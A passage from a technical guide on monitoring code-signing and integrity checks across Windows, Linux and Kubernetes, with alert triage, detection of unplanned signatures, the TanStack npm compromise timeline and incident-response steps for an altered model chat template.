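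Windows has a separate log for scripts, which needs more careful interpretation. Event 8029 means that App Control blocked a script, but the effect depends on the program running the script. PowerShell, for example, still runs it with restrictions. Server Core, a reduced version of Windows for servers, does not have the script log.

When a signature check fails on Linux, the user may see only "Permission denied", according to the IMA documentation, and could mistake the failure for an ordinary problem with access rights. The audit log shows the cause. In one of openEuler's sample records, someone used the bash shell to open the file /root/test, and IMA recorded that the file lacked a required signature.

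Records of successful checks are useful too. If the company learns that a validly signed package contained malware, it needs to know which machines ran it, and a log of failures won't show that. App Control normally records nothing when it allows a file. Windows can keep a more detailed log of successful checks, but Microsoft says it covers only the operating system loader and code that runs in the kernel. On Linux, administrators can have IMA log the hash of every program that runs, but they have to write the rule themselves because none of the built-in policies includes one.

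The company should also record changes to the checks themselves. For instance, Windows logs event 3099 when it loads an App Control policy, and an unexpected 3099 event could mean that an intruder has installed a weaker policy.

Machines should send all these records to a separate system right away, because an intruder with administrator rights may delete the local copies. Microsoft's *Querying App Control events centrally using Advanced hunting* gives a sample query that summarizes a week of events from all of a company's monitored computers. Combining Windows, Linux and Kubernetes records is harder because their formats differ. In 2025, NIST added a control on using a defined format for security logs, partly to help teams reconstruct incidents faster.

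### Automated responses

NIST's control on integrity, SI-7, lists several things a system can do when it detects an unauthorized change:

- SI-7(2) has it notify chosen staff automatically.
- SI-7(5) has it shut down, restart or apply another measure that the organization has chosen. NIST's examples include reversing the change.
- SI-7(7) makes certain detections part of the organization's incident response, so that staff track and correct them.
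- SI-7(8) has it create an audit record, or alert the current user or chosen staff.

The organization decides how to respond for each component. If a check could not finish, the machine can try again. If the content has changed, the machine should refuse to load the file and alert someone.

Restarting the machine is a poor response to an altered file because the file stays on the disk and the restart erases any evidence in memory. Reversing the change restores the service but overwrites the attacker's file, so the machine should save a copy first.

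### When almost every alert is a false alarm

Suppose the company's machines start components 10,000 times a day, and 0.1% of those starts fail a check for harmless reasons. That makes 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If an attack causes one more failed check that year, only 1 alert in 3,651 is real, even though every check worked correctly.

The assumed rate of 0.1% may be too low, since pnpm's check for missing provenance blocked 1.6% of popular packages. Even at 0.1%, spending 15 minutes on each alert would take more than 900 hours a year.

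In enforcing mode, an altered file doesn't load even if nobody reads the alert, but staff who have seen thousands of false alarms may approve an override without looking closely. In warning mode, the file loads anyway, so the only protection is for someone to notice the alert and act on it.

Grouping alerts by cause and component makes the work manageable. With an invented breakdown, the year might look like this:

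| Cause | Component | Alerts | Cases for a person to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature service unreachable | All | 2,400 | 12 outages |
| Corrupt download | Model weights | 900 | 3 faulty disks |
| New signer not yet in the policy | Drivers and packages | 350 | 7 releases |
| Changed content | Chat template | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 3,651 | 23 |

The machines automatically retry the 900 corrupt downloads, which leaves three cases that keep failing and need attention. The attack is now one case in 23, and the only one in which a chat template has changed. A real attack on shared storage would probably stand out more, because every server that started afterward would report the same component and the same wrong hash.

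Grouping alerts becomes risky when staff start to hide whole groups. Customers of Microsoft's Defender security service received very large numbers of alerts about PowerShell loading unsigned files, which were Microsoft's own and had been compiled on each device. Microsoft advised customers not to ignore the alerts, because an attacker might try to pass off an unsigned file as Microsoft's. It suggested filtering them out of other searches by the program involved and the file name ending "ni.dll".

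The same filter would hide an attacker who got PowerShell to load a malicious file with that ending. Removing the cause is better, and Microsoft says customers can often do so by regenerating the files with a newer version of its .NET software. NIST's 2025 changes likewise include a control on finding the root cause of failed updates. If the company in the example reduced its harmless failures to 0.01%, it would have 365 false alarms a year before any grouping.

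### Looking for signatures that nobody planned

None of these alerts would catch malware with a valid signature from the expected signer, because the check succeeds. The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance, and the malicious LiteLLM images almost certainly had valid signatures.

The publisher is in the best position to notice, because it has a record of what it meant to release. It can compare that record with the signatures made in its name and the files on the registry:

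| Planned release? | Signature in the log? | File on the registry? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A normal release |
| No | Yes | No | A test, or someone preparing an attack |
| No | Yes | Yes | A hijacked pipeline or a stolen key |
| No | No | Yes | A stolen upload password or token |

The log of the hardware security module or signing service records signatures made with a stored key. For keyless signing, the signatures are in the public transparency log. Sigstore's free program rekor-monitor searches Sigstore's log for a chosen identity. The list of planned releases must be kept outside the build pipeline, because an attacker who takes over the pipeline could otherwise add a release to the list.

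An alert from this comparison is much more likely to indicate an attack than a failed check is, because a publisher makes far fewer signatures than its machines make checks, which leaves fewer chances for a false alarm. If harmless mistakes produce two unexplained signatures a year and an attack produces a third, one in three of that year's alerts is a real attack.

Comparing signatures with the list of planned releases would have missed the SolarWinds attack, because the attackers hid their backdoor in releases that the company had planned. Finding that kind of change requires comparing the release with a second, independent build.

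### TanStack's failed runs

TanStack's pipeline produced an even simpler warning sign: new packages appeared on npm from release runs that ended in failure. The security company Strobes lists the times on May 11:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:20:39 | The first 42 malicious versions appear on npm |
| 19:20:47 | The first release run ends in failure |
| 19:26:14 | Another 42 malicious versions appear |
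| 19:26:20 | The second release run ends in failure |

SLSA recommends an alert for any package published during a failed run. At TanStack, such an alert could have gone off eight seconds after the first upload. If it had also suspended the pipeline's right to publish, it might have prevented the second set of uploads, nearly five and a half minutes later.

TanStack, which learned of the attack from outsiders, later acknowledged that it needed better internal monitoring, according to InfoQ. SLSA estimates that an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic, because outsiders detected the attack in only about half an hour, and removing most of the files still depended on npm. An earlier alert would still have helped users who installed the packages in that first half hour.

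Users could not have relied on their own tools for this, because standard provenance checkers don't check whether the build run succeeded. If the malware had not broken the tests, the alert would not have gone off either, but comparing published versions with planned releases could still have found 84 versions that no maintainer had meant to publish. For a project that releases automatically after each accepted change, the version numbers that maintainers approved can serve as the plan.

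### From an alert to a decision about the key

Suppose the chat template from the earlier example, in which an attacker changed a 0 to a 9, fails its check on 40 servers. All 40 report the same wrong hash. The company can respond in five steps:

1. Isolate the affected systems. Staff block further downloads from the storage that supplied the template. They disconnect any machine that loaded it, perhaps because it was still in warning mode, but leave the power on so that investigators can examine its memory. Servers that refused the template can return to the last verified release.
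2. Preserve the file. Someone copies the template, its signature, the manifest and the logs to storage that nobody can edit, and records their hashes. This has to happen quickly, because Kubernetes deletes a service's temporary files when it removes the failed containers. For a public package, the registry may remove the malicious release before the company has a copy.
3. Compare the file with a known good copy. That copy has to come from somewhere the attacker could not reach, such as an offline archive. If the two match, the manifest or the verifier is at fault. Here they differ by one character, which shows that someone has weakened the safety instructions.
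4. Check what the signer has been doing. Staff look for unplanned signatures in the key-use log or transparency log, and search the records of successful checks for machines that loaded anything suspicious. Outside investigators can help if the logs still exist. After the TanStack attack, Grafana Labs gave the security company Mandiant access to its logs for an independent review.
5. Decide whether to revoke the key. The attacker changed the template but could not sign it, so if step 4 finds no unplanned signatures, the key is probably safe. Revoking it could block genuine releases and would not keep the attacker out of the storage. The company should change the storage passwords and find out how the attacker got in.

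If step 4 reveals a signature that nobody can explain, the company should stop signing, regain control of the pipeline, and then replace and revoke the key. The date of the earliest unexplained signature helps the company choose a revocation date. CoSAI recommends that users of a model set their own rules about whom to trust, partly because this makes it easier to react to a compromise. A customer with such rules can reject the signer as soon as it hears of the problem, without waiting for the revocation.
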